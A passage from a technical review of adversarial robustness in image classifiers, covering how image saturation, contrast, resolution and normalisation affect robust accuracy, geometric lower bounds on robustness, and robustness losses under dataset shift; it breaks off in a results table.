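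Gamma correction also changes the distances between pixel values unevenly. With γ = 0.6, the dark values 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.105 apart, and the light values 0.7 and 0.8 become 0.067 apart. With γ = 1.4, these gaps are 0.080 and 0.125. The effect on robustness should therefore depend on whether the useful details are in the dark or the light parts of the images. Two collections of similar photographs could give different robust accuracies just because their cameras used different exposure settings.

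The other test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. An edge detector produced a second version that shows only outlines in black and white.

| Dataset | Clean, standard training | Clean, PGD training | Robust, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Outlines only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines contain less information, and standard training is less accurate on them. But they are binary, so the rounding argument applies and adversarial training loses almost no accuracy. Either version would be a harder benchmark than MNIST, but only the greyscale version makes robustness much harder to reach.

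### Other explanations that the experiments tested

Saturation moves pixel values towards 0 and 1, which limits the changes an attacker can make. An attacker can make a mid-grey pixel lighter or darker by up to ε, but can only make a black pixel lighter. This restriction compounds across the 3,072 pixel values of an image, so the volume of the permitted set is on average about 2²⁹⁸⁸ times as large for an original CIFAR-10 image as for a fully saturated one.

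To test whether the lost room explains the gain in robustness, Ding and colleagues let the attack go below 0 and above 1. Robust accuracy hardly moved:

| Dataset version | Values kept between 0 and 1 | No such restriction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarised | 98.1% | 96.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed, window of 5 | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 43.2% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 4 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
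| CIFAR-10, fully saturated | 79.7% | 79.4% |

They rejected the explanation. The additional room is of little use, probably because making a black pixel "blacker than black" only moves it further from the midpoint used for rounding.

Saturation also increases the distance between classes. Ding and colleagues measured this by the l2 distances from images to their nearest neighbours in other classes, averaged over the closest cases. Across the altered datasets, larger distances generally went with higher robust accuracy. To see whether distance was enough to explain the differences, they shrank the contrast of original and binarised MNIST until the distances matched those of the smoothed versions:

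| Distance between classes | Smoothed | Original, reduced contrast | Binarised, reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

Robust accuracy still differed by up to 9 points at the same distance, so distance cannot fully explain it. The rounding argument fits the binarised digits much better. In the last row, their contrast is 79% of the original, so the pixel values are about 0.105 and 0.895. Rounding still undoes any change smaller than 0.395, well above the limit of 0.3. An average distance over whole images does not measure this gap in the pixel values.

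Wider networks raised robust accuracy on MNIST but not on the CIFAR-10 test images. On MNIST with a smoothing window of 8, robust accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1% as the network grew from an eighth of the usual width to the full width. On binarised MNIST, it rose only from 94.5% to 98.1%, so the smoothed digits seem to need a larger network than the binarised ones. Making a CIFAR-10 network four times as wide raised robust accuracy on the original training images from 50.4% to 90.3%, but lowered it on the test images from 45.5% to 43.2%.

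More training images raised robust accuracy on every CIFAR-10 version, with no sign of levelling off at the full 50,000. On MNIST, the gains stopped at about 27,000. Binarised MNIST and fully saturated CIFAR-10 differed in how much they benefited from more data, although both contain only zeros and ones. Ding and colleagues did not find a definitive explanation.

### Transforming images before or after the attack

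In these experiments, the attacker changes an image that is already saturated. In a working system, the attacker would usually change the image first, and the software would then amplify the attack when it saturated the image. Saturating inputs is therefore not a general way to make classifiers more robust. For example, if an attacker moves a pixel from 0.495 to 0.505, saturation at level 4 turns this change of 0.01 into a change of 0.1, from 0.45 to 0.55. Full saturation turns it into a jump from black to white. For the same reason, robustness on outlines is not evidence of robustness against an attacker who alters the photograph before the edge detector runs.

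Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested this order by rounding each pixel value to the nearest of a few fixed values after the attack. They attacked the classifiers with Athalye and colleagues' gradient substitution. Rounding to two values was enough to make MNIST classifiers much more robust. Rounding worked less well on Fashion-MNIST and gave no substantial improvement on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a dataset of German traffic signs.

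Choosing the fixed values to suit the dataset did not solve the problem. A rounding step preserves accuracy only if it does not merge shades that the classifier needs to tell apart. It resists an attack only if the shades it keeps are more than 2ε apart and hardly any pixel values lie near the boundaries between them. MNIST meets both conditions because its pixels form two groups at opposite ends of the range, whereas photographs contain every shade in between, so many of their values always lie close to a boundary.

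### Applying ε to normalised images

Many networks receive normalised pixel values. The software takes values between 0 and 1, subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ. An l-infinity limit of ε on the original values then becomes ε/σ on the normalised ones, and the permitted range of 0 to 1 becomes (0 − μ)/σ to (1 − μ)/σ. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), which uses images made from financial data, fixes ε on the original pixel scale and converts it whenever the network takes normalised inputs.

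Leaving out the conversion can badly distort a result. With σ = 0.25, a limit of 8/255 should become about 0.125. Applying 8/255 directly to the normalised values tests a limit of only 2/255 on the original pixel values. For the network that Hou and Liu trained at 8/255, this mistake would add almost 33 percentage points to the measured robust accuracy. If the colour channels have different values of σ, the l2 ball of permitted perturbations becomes an ellipsoid in normalised values, so no single l2 limit there is equivalent to the original one.

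Ding and colleagues normalised each CIFAR-10 image by its own mean and standard deviation, but this doesn't cancel the effect of saturation. In normalised units, the attacker can change an image with σ = 0.25 by about 0.125, but a half-black, half-white image, which has σ = 0.5, by only half as much. This factor of two is too small to explain why the attack almost never succeeded on highly saturated images, and the gap in pixel values around the midpoint is a better explanation.

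### Resolution and contrast

Enlarging an image gives an l-infinity attacker more pixels to change at the same ε, but it may also help the network recognise the content. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) measured the balance for networks trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, without retraining them for other sizes. The results for a ConvNeXt-B:

| Width of test images | Clean | l-infinity, 4/255 | l-infinity, 8/255 |
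|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 29.5% |
| 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 31.0% |
| 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 27.9% |

Slightly larger images improved both clean and robust accuracy. At 320 pixels, the attacker's advantage outweighed the network's at 8/255 but not at 4/255.

With l2 attacks, the comparison between image sizes depends on whether the attack limit ε grows with the image. Doubling an image's width and height by copying each pixel into a two-by-two block doubles the l2 distance between any two images but leaves the l-infinity distance unchanged. A fixed l2 limit therefore becomes stricter for the attacker as images grow, at least for changes that cover whole blocks. When the l2 limit grew in proportion to the width, larger ImageNet images gave marginal gains in robustness.

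The same ε can affect images within one dataset differently. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared attacked images of high and low contrast from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Large changes left high-contrast images recognisable but could make a low-contrast image look like another class. They also judged that changes become visible at a smaller ε on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, and set the limit for changes that people cannot see at 4/255 for SVHN and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They supported the role of contrast with example images and did not measure human answers, but the effect is what the ruler reading would predict.

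### Later evidence and what benchmarks can claim

Few later studies seem to have repeated the central experiment, in which adversarial training starts from scratch on each altered dataset. Zimmerli and colleagues cite the finding but don't retest it. Ding and colleagues ran only l-infinity attacks, so the size of the effect for l2 training remains uncertain.

*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) is the closest later study. Pan and Zufelt trained new networks on images with half, normal and double contrast and attacked them at l-infinity limits from 2/255 to 16/255. Higher contrast mostly gave higher accuracy under attack. On MNIST, the half-contrast network was about 7 to 8 points less accurate than the others at 2/255, and the gap reached 33 points under a single-step attack at 16/255. On CIFAR-10, double contrast sometimes gave lower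 accuracy than normal contrast at 16/255.

Pan and Zufelt also varied the image size. Smaller MNIST images were usually harder to attack, while CIFAR-100 networks did best at the original 32 by 32 pixels. They used standard training throughout, so their results show how contrast and size affect undefended networks, not the robustness that adversarial training can reach. On ImageNet, the attacks left so little accuracy that Pan and Zufelt drew no conclusions.

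*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) compared adversarial training on medical images at ε = 4/255 and 8/255. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary test images at both values, slightly more at 8/255. The comparison didn't vary the preprocessing, so it doesn't show whether a different scanner setting or contrast adjustment would change the robustness reached.

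Dataset preparation can also affect benchmark results. Chen and colleagues removed traffic-sign images with an average brightness below 50 out of 255 because dark images are easier to attack. This is reasonable, but it raises the measured robustness of any classifier tested on the remaining images.

*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proposes measuring robustness over a range of limits rather than at a single one, using the area under the curve of accuracy against ε. Someone still has to choose the range, and changing the contrast of the images stretches or compresses the whole curve.

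A leaderboard can still compare training methods fairly when they all use the same images, pixel scale and ε, but its absolute figures are much less likely to hold on other data. A method with 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 might do far better or worse on photographs with a different exposure, even after retraining on them. Anyone who needs a robustness figure for a particular camera or scanner should train and test on images from that device, and apply ε at the processing stage where an attacker could change them.

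## What the geometry of the data allows

Retraining on altered images can't show by itself whether the data or the training method limits robustness. One way to separate the two is to consider the best possible classifier given the exact distribution of images and labels. An invertible change to the pixel values doesn't affect this classifier's clean error, because the classifier can undo the change and answer as before. But its robust error can change, since the attacker perturbs the transformed image, and undoing the transformation may enlarge the perturbation.

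### Two tasks with the same clean error

Ding and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks on random images whose pixel values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one task, the label depends on whether the first pixel value is above 0.5. In the other, it depends on whether the sum of all pixel values is above half its maximum. An invertible map turns one task into the other, and each has a classifier that makes no errors on clean images.

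Suppose the images have 3,072 pixel values, like those in CIFAR-10, and the l-infinity limit is 8/255. In the one-pixel task, the attack succeeds only if the first pixel value is within 0.031 of the threshold, which is true of 6.3% of images. In the sum task, the attacker can move every pixel value and so shift the sum by about 96. The sum has a standard deviation of only 16, so almost every image is within reach of the threshold. Ding and colleagues prove that the robust error is at least

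1 − 1/(4dε²)

where d is the number of pixel values. This gives 91.7%. The proof uses 1/4 as the variance of a pixel value, and the exact variance of 1/12 raises the bound to 97.2%. The true figure is higher still, because only a few random images in a billion have a sum six standard deviations from the threshold.

Both figures are for the classifier with perfect clean accuracy, which isn't always the most robust one. In the sum task, a classifier that gives every image the same label has 50% robust accuracy, while the one with perfect clean accuracy has almost none.

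### Concentration of measure

The sum task is an example of *concentration of measure*. In a space with many dimensions, any set that fills a fair share of the volume comes close to almost every point. For a set that fills a share v of the unit cube, the share of the cube within an l2 distance ε of the set is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(v) + ε√(2π) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

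Ding and colleagues apply this to uniformly distributed images in ten equally large classes. For a classifier with perfect clean accuracy, each class fills a tenth of the cube and the other nine fill v = 0.9 of it. With ε = 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1.28 + 1.25) ≈ 0.994, so at most 0.6% of the cube is inside a given class and out of the attacker's reach. That is about 6% of the class, so the attacker succeeds on at least 94% of the images, whatever shape the classes have.

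The same formula holds for l-infinity attacks, since a change with an l2 length of ε never moves a pixel value by more than ε. But it guarantees less for these attacks, only that at least 13% of the images are vulnerable at 8/255. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that the l-infinity bound is weak but nearly tight. The one-pixel task confirms this, because its classifier has a robust error of 6.3% at 8/255, the minimum that the formula gives for two equal classes.

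Ding and colleagues calculate that, for uniform data in a ball of radius 1 with 3,072 dimensions, an l2 attack of 0.09 succeeds on at least 97% of the images. They suggest that CIFAR-10 may be harder than MNIST partly because its images are distributed more like a ball than a cube. The comparison doesn't show that a cube is the safer shape, however, because the two shapes differ in size. Two random points are typically 22.6 apart in the cube and 1.4 apart in the ball, so an l2 attack of 0.5 in the cube is a smaller relative change than one of 0.09 in the ball.

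Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to data that are not uniform and to classifiers that make mistakes. Let U be the highest density of a class, relative to uniform data. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, the share of its images that are misclassified or within an l2 distance ε of an error is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

At most one class can occupy more than half of the cube, so the bound applies to every class except possibly one. If there are ten classes, each distributed uniformly over a tenth of the cube, U is 10, and at ε = 1 the bound is 99.7%.

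### A tiny error rate can be enough

The uniform examples are hard for any accurate classifier. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled "Adversarial Spheres"), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which points of one class lie on a sphere of radius 1 and points of the other lie on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. A simple classifier that checks whether a point is more or less than 1.15 from the centre makes no errors and withstands any l2 change shorter than 0.15.

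Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million such points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new points. But an attack that moved along the inner sphere, where the true label never changes, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They proved that any classifier with some errors on the inner sphere must have them close to most points. The most harmless arrangement puts all the errors in one cap around a pole, but even a small cap in 500 dimensions reaches almost to the equator, where nearly all the points are. Their approximation for the greatest possible average distance to an error, Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)/√n for n dimensions, gives:

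| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest average distance to an error, n = 500 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |

Doubling the distance requires a 10,000-fold reduction in errors. The trained networks came close to this limit, so on the spheres their vulnerability follows from their error rate. The limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes bounds that depend on a classifier's test error from bounds that hold for every classifier.

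Image data allows more robustness than the spheres do. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of "errors" that contains 1% of the digits but is an average l2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The constructed set doesn't come from a real classifier, but it shows that a 1% error rate alone doesn't force errors to be close on MNIST. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that sphere geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

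### Real images are not uniform

The certified network that Ding and colleagues trained on binarised MNIST, described earlier, is a counterexample to any general claim that high dimension rules out robustness. Its clean error is 2.35%, and its robust error is at most 3.00% at an l-infinity limit of 0.3. For uniform data with ten equal classes, the concentration formula gives a perfect classifier a robust error of at least 79% at the same limit.

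Shafahi and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle the matter for photographs. Suppose the images of one class fill a cube that covers half the range of every pixel value. With 3,072 pixel values, its volume is 2⁻³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁹²⁵, so U is about 10⁹²⁵. Their formula then gives no information unless ε is at least about 18, which is not far below the typical distance between two random images.

Robustness depends on whether the classes occupy separate small regions, so a high density doesn't guarantee it. If all ten classes share the smaller cube, doubling the contrast turns it into the full cube and an attack of size 0.25 into one of size 0.5. By the earlier calculation, attacks of size 0.25 in the smaller cube therefore succeed on at least 94% of the images.

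*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) turns this into two theorems about l2 attacks. The first is that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. This is because a robustly classified image must lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, and almost none of a high-dimensional region's volume is that far from the boundary. In a 3,072-dimensional ball of radius 1, only about four parts in a hundred trillion of the volume lie more than 0.01 below the surface.

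The second theorem shows that if each class has all but a share δ of its probability in its own small region, and at most a share γ within 2ε of another class's region, then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. This classifier assigns everything within ε of a region to that region's class, much like the nearest-class rule of Yang and colleagues.

Pal and colleagues give an example in which one class lies in a small cap around the pole of a sphere and the other is spread evenly over the rest. The first class gets denser towards the pole, with distances from the pole uniform between 0 and 0.1, so an attack of size 0.01 can push only a tenth of its points across the edge of the cap. In high dimensions, hardly any points of the second class lie near the edge. If the two classes are equally likely, the robust error is therefore about 5%. Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no information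 here because the density is unlimited at the pole.

Papers in this literature use the word "concentration" in different senses. The survey *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) uses it for how quickly a set of errors grows when every point may move by ε, so high concentration is bad for robustness. Pal and colleagues use it for data packed into a small volume, which robustness requires.

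We don't know the exact distribution of photographs, so the second theorem can't be applied to them directly. The measured distances between classes are encouraging, but they don't prove that a robust classifier exists, because samples can be far apart even when there is none.

Shafahi and colleagues used a thought experiment, Big MNIST, to separate dimension from the other properties of the data. They replaced each MNIST pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels and proved that the limits on l2 robustness stay the same if ε also grows by a factor of b. A classifier can average each block and then use the best classifier for the original digits, and averaging shrinks any l2 change by at least a factor of b.

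Networks with standard training became far easier to attack as the MNIST digits were enlarged, but with adversarial training, the tolerated ε doubled each time the width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best classifier. CIFAR-10 networks were much less robust than networks for MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although the two datasets have almost the same number of pixel values (3,072 and 3,136). Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images. They also suspect, from the shape of the robustness curve, that the adversarially trained MNIST networks were near the best possible robustness, but this is weak evidence.

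### Lower bounds computed from real images

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used the distances between images to compute a limit on how robust any classifier can be. If a cat picture and a horse picture are at most 2ε apart, an attacker who can move each by up to ε can move both to their midpoint. Any classifier gives that point a single label, so it fails on at least one of the two pictures.

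One horse may be close to several cats, so the method finds the largest set of such pairs in which no picture appears twice. With k pictures per class and m pairs in this set, every classifier has a robust error of at least m/(2k). For example, if two of four cats can be paired with two of four horses, the minimum is 2/8, or 25%. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier attains this minimum. Their general theorem replaces the pairing with *optimal transport*, which moves one class's probability onto the other's with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty for moving probability between two images is 0 per unit if the attacker can make them identical, and 1 otherwise.

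One experiment used 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For l-infinity attacks, the classes were so well separated that the bounds on error were of little interest. For l2 attacks, adversarial training had a higher error than the minimum possible, and the gap widened as ε grew. Training failed to converge when ε exceeded 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

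The minimum error reached 50% at a much larger ε on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets. Judged by the distances between images, CIFAR-10's two classes are therefore the easiest to separate robustly, but adversarial training failed on them at the smallest ε.

This result is evidence that training does not reach the minimum possible error, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. The minimum was calculated for 4,000 known images, and a classifier could reach it by memorising them. A larger sample would contain closer pairs, so the minimum error on new images could be much higher. The bound is most useful for ruling out values of ε that are too large for any classifier.

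For two classes with normally distributed features, Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the exact minimum error under attack, without sampling. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of two features, and the class averages are (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). The best clean classifier misclassifies 5.7%. The same classifier is also the best against an l2 attack of 0.5, with an error of 14.0%. An l-infinity attacker with the same limit can shift both features by 0.5 at once, which is enough to remove the difference between the class averages in the second feature. The best defence is to ignore that feature, which gives a robust error of 15.9% and raises the clean error to 6.7%.

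In this setting, whether clean and robust accuracy conflict depends on the norm. They don't conflict under l2 attacks because the noise and the set of allowed perturbations are each equally large in every direction. If some features were noisier than others, the best classifier could change with ε under l2 attacks too.

### When a robust classifier exists but training misses it

On the two spheres, training can fall well short of what the data allow. Gilmer and colleagues also tried a simpler network that squares its internal values, so it can represent the perfect solution exactly. With 50 million training points, it learned that solution. With one million, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 directions, and adversarial examples existed. When they started standard training from a perfect solution, the average loss continued to fall,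 but the network had adversarial examples within 1,000 steps.

Adversarial training doesn't reliably fix this. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) cites experiments in which standard networks became extremely difficult to train robustly on the spheres as the dimension grew. It also describes a simple feature that solves the task. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, while two on a sphere of radius 1.3 are about 1.84 apart. Linking all points closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore connects the inner sphere's points and leaves the outer ones isolated. A small attack on a new point doesn't change its links.

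Adversarial training could also be inefficient when data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, credit Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) with drawing attention to this gap. Training against an l2 attack covers a ball of radius ε around each training image, but the classifier should be right everywhere within ε of the surface. Most of that region's volume is at a distance close to ε from the surface.

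If the data lie on a 20-dimensional surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions, a typical point in the volume within ε of the surface is about 0.9997ε away from it. By Pythagoras, the ball of radius ε around a training image contains such a point only if the image is within about ε/39 of the place on the surface closest to that point. Covering the volume would therefore take about 39²⁰, or almost 10³², times as many images as covering the surface alone with patches of radius ε.

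Networks don't need such coverage, since adversarial training on 50,000 images gives substantial robustness on new ones. But the training loss doesn't determine how they generalise between the balls. Salvatore and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial examples also exist on the surface, as Gilmer and colleagues found on the spheres, so leaving the surface doesn't fully explain them.

Pal and colleagues built a classifier that uses low-dimensional structure directly. It assumes that each class lies near a flat surface through the origin. It expresses a new image as a combination of a few training images and takes a vote among their labels. On MNIST, it provably withstood some changes that fooled *randomised smoothing*, a common certified method that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. Randomised smoothing also withstood some changes that Pal's classifier did not. Real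 datasets may not fit the flat-surface assumption, and the existence theorem gives no general method for building a robust classifier.

Many classifiers can fit a limited dataset, and regularisation, such as weight decay, influences which one training finds. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues) studies which norm the penalty should use when a high-dimensional classifier separates two classes. It finds that when training data are scarce, the choice of norm matters more as ε grows. This fits the earlier linear examples, in which the effect of each type of attack depends on a different norm of the weights. The penalty affects which classifier training finds but does not change the best one the data allow.

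### How many dimensions a network's classes fill

Salvatore and colleagues propose that networks are vulnerable because they assign far too many images to each class. They define a class's *perceptual manifold* as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. They sample this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until that probability exceeds 90%.

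Their main measure of dimension is the *participation ratio*. It uses the variances λᵢ of the samples along their principal directions:

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in others, the participation ratio is 20. With variances of 8, 1 and 1, it is (8 + 1 + 1)² / (8² + 1² + 1²) = 100/66, or about 1.5, because 80% of the variation is in one direction. A second measure of dimension compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, but it gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

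The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, but only about 10 for the real photographs in a class. On ImageNet, it was more than 130,000 for a standard network and about 20 for photographs. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, it was more than 135,000 both for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a meaningless string of letters.

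Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. In the more robust networks, the classes were lower-dimensional and further from random noise. The classes of the most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, still far above those of photographs. Most of the sampled images looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional classes of a very robust network were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

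A simple geometric model gives one reason to expect this pattern. If a class is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions, the expected squared distance to it from a random point includes a term (D − d)/6, which shrinks as d grows. In simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, fourteen times the usual l2 limit on CIFAR-10. The model therefore explains the direction of the effect, but not why attacks within that limit succeed.

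The correlation is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the two measurements are not independent. Each sample starts as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a standard network becomes confident after a tiny change, the finished samples are still nearly identical to the original noise, so their participation ratio is close to the maximum. A high dimension may then be another sign that the class is close to the starting points.

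The true dimension of a robust class cannot be as low as 20, because a robust classifier must give the right label throughout the permitted set around each image. That set extends in every direction. The participation ratio can still be low because it gives little weight to directions with little variation.

The 90% threshold may also favour robust networks. Robust networks typically give the correct class 60–70% probability on test images, while standard networks often give it 95% or more. The same threshold therefore selects unusually confident cases from a robust network and ordinary ones from a standard network. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a constant would test this, since it changes which images pass the threshold but not the true robust accuracy. Testing whether lower dimension causes robustness would require training networks to reduce the dimension directly, and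 none of the 18 networks was trained that way.

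## How much robustness is lost on shifted test data

A classifier often has to work on images unlike those it was trained on, because the camera, the weather or the style of picture has changed. Under this kind of change, called dataset shift, the classes stay the same but the distribution of the inputs differs. Clean accuracy on shifted images measures how well a network classifies them without an attack, and robust accuracy measures how well it classifies them when an attacker also alters them. Ding and colleagues measured neither, because they retrained a network on each changed version of a dataset. A network that was not trained on the shifted images can do much worse.

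### Shifted images without an attack

Many tests use artificial corruptions. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images under 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital changes such as reduced contrast or JPEG compression. ImageNet-C applies the same corruptions to ImageNet.

Early results conflicted on whether adversarial training helps on corrupted images. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reported that l-infinity training can strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet and MNIST images, especially with fog and low contrast. An earlier study had found an improvement on CIFAR-10-C.

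The size of the training limit, ε, explains much of the disagreement. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, note that earlier comparisons used published robust networks without adjusting ε. They trained ResNet-18 networks at several l-infinity limits and found the best accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at about 1/255. At the usual 8/255, the network did slightly worse than one with standard training because it had lost too much clean accuracy.

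The table compares clean accuracy on shifted images in three studies. The medical figures are balanced accuracies, which give every class equal weight.

| Shifted test images | Limit in adversarial training | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | l-infinity, 1/255 | 74.6% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | l-infinity, 8/255 | 74.6% | 73.8% |
| ImageNet-100-C | l2, best of several | 47.5% | 48.4% |
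| Corrupted tissue images (PathMNIST) | l-infinity, 4/255 | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Corrupted retinal scans (OctMNIST) | l-infinity, 4/255 | 27.7% | 60.9% |
| Unseen picture style (PACS) | l-infinity, 2/255 | 80.2% | 75.3% |
| Unseen camera location (TerraIncognita) | l-infinity, 2/255 | 44.1% | 27.5% |

On CIFAR-10-C, l2 training did slightly better than l-infinity training, reaching 83.4% accuracy. It raised average accuracy in each category of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital), but lowered accuracy on fog and low contrast. The networks' confidence also matched their accuracy better, with an average mismatch of 10.5 points instead of 16.6. The simpler method of adding random noise to half of the training images reached 85.0%, but the comparison favours that method because CIFAR-10-C includes Gaussian noise.

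In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary tissue images from 88.6% to 76.1% but nearly doubled it on corrupted ones. Accuracy on corrupted images improved in four of the five datasets, all except chest X-rays for pneumonia. None of the networks had trained on similar corruptions, and according to the paper, such training might narrow the gap.

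The last two rows come from *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* by Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), who trained on images from several sources, called domains, and tested on a domain left out of training. The domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS, and wildlife cameras at different places in TerraIncognita. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on the unseen domain by 5 to 17 points in all four of their datasets.

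Results on corrupted digits are mixed too. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) tested MNIST networks on 15 corruptions. Adversarial training did well on images with an added stripe but failed on changes in brightness. Training for certified robustness also failed on brightness but did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges.

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training moderately improved performance on audio recordings under a natural shift. The researchers trained networks on recordings that each focus on one bird, then tested them on continuous field recordings with background noise and overlapping calls. They measured mean average precision, which is 1 when a network ranks every recording of a species above all others. Adversarial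 training raised the average score over seven test sets from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network design and to 0.42 for another. The second design's score rose from 0.25 to 0.32 on a noisy set from Peru and stayed at 0.68 on the easiest set.

Test sets further from the training recordings tended to show larger gains, but the rank correlation was only 0.43 for the better of two training methods and 0.75 for the other. With seven test sets, neither correlation is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Adversarial training here also perturbed the networks' weights, so the altered inputs may not account for the whole gain.

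Adversarial training can therefore help with unattacked images that are noisy or distorted, particularly at a small ε, but it doesn't help with every kind of dataset shift.

### How OODRobustBench attacks shifted images

These accuracies were all measured without an attack. The broadest measurement of robust accuracy under dataset shift is OODRobustBench, by Li and colleagues, which also includes the tests on unseen attacks described earlier. Of its 706 models, 396 were trained against l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, 239 against l2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 56 against l-infinity attacks on ImageNet. The other 15 were trained against attacks without norm limits or against corruptions. Li and colleagues took 187 of the models from published work and trained the rest.

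The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts. Fifteen are the standard corruptions, and the other eight are separately collected test sets, four for each dataset:

- For CIFAR-10, they are CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, both drawn from the same photo collection as the original; CINIC, which uses shrunken ImageNet photographs; and CIFAR10-R, which contains artistic renditions such as drawings.
- For ImageNet, they are ImageNet-V2, a new collection of similar photographs; ImageNet-R, with artistic renditions; ImageNet-A, with photographs chosen because standard networks get them wrong; and ObjectNet, with objects in varied positions and against varied backgrounds.

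The attacker alters the shifted image, using the same norm and ε as in training. With five severity levels per corruption, each model needs 79 tests on shifted images and one on the original test set. AutoAttack would take too long, so Li and colleagues used MM5, a minimum-margin attack that is about 32 times as fast. On the original test images, robust accuracies measured with MM5 differed from AutoAttack's by an average of 0.16 points. For ten models checked on corrupted images, the differences were 0.1 to 0.4 points, too small to affect the main results.

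The overall score is the mean of two averages, one over the four separately collected test sets and one over all the corruptions, so each collected set counts for an eighth of the score and each corruption for a thirtieth. For a model that will be used mostly in fog, the fog result is more useful than the overall score.

### The size of the loss

Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for the CIFAR-10 l-infinity models, 20 points for the CIFAR-10 l2 models and 27 points for the ImageNet models. The table gives results for four networks, including the most robust one in each group:

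| Network | Clean, original images | Clean, shifted | Robust, original images | Robust, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity: WideResNet-70-16 with generated images | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity: small ResNet with single-step training | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, l2: WideResNet-70-16 with generated images | 95.5% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 60.8% |
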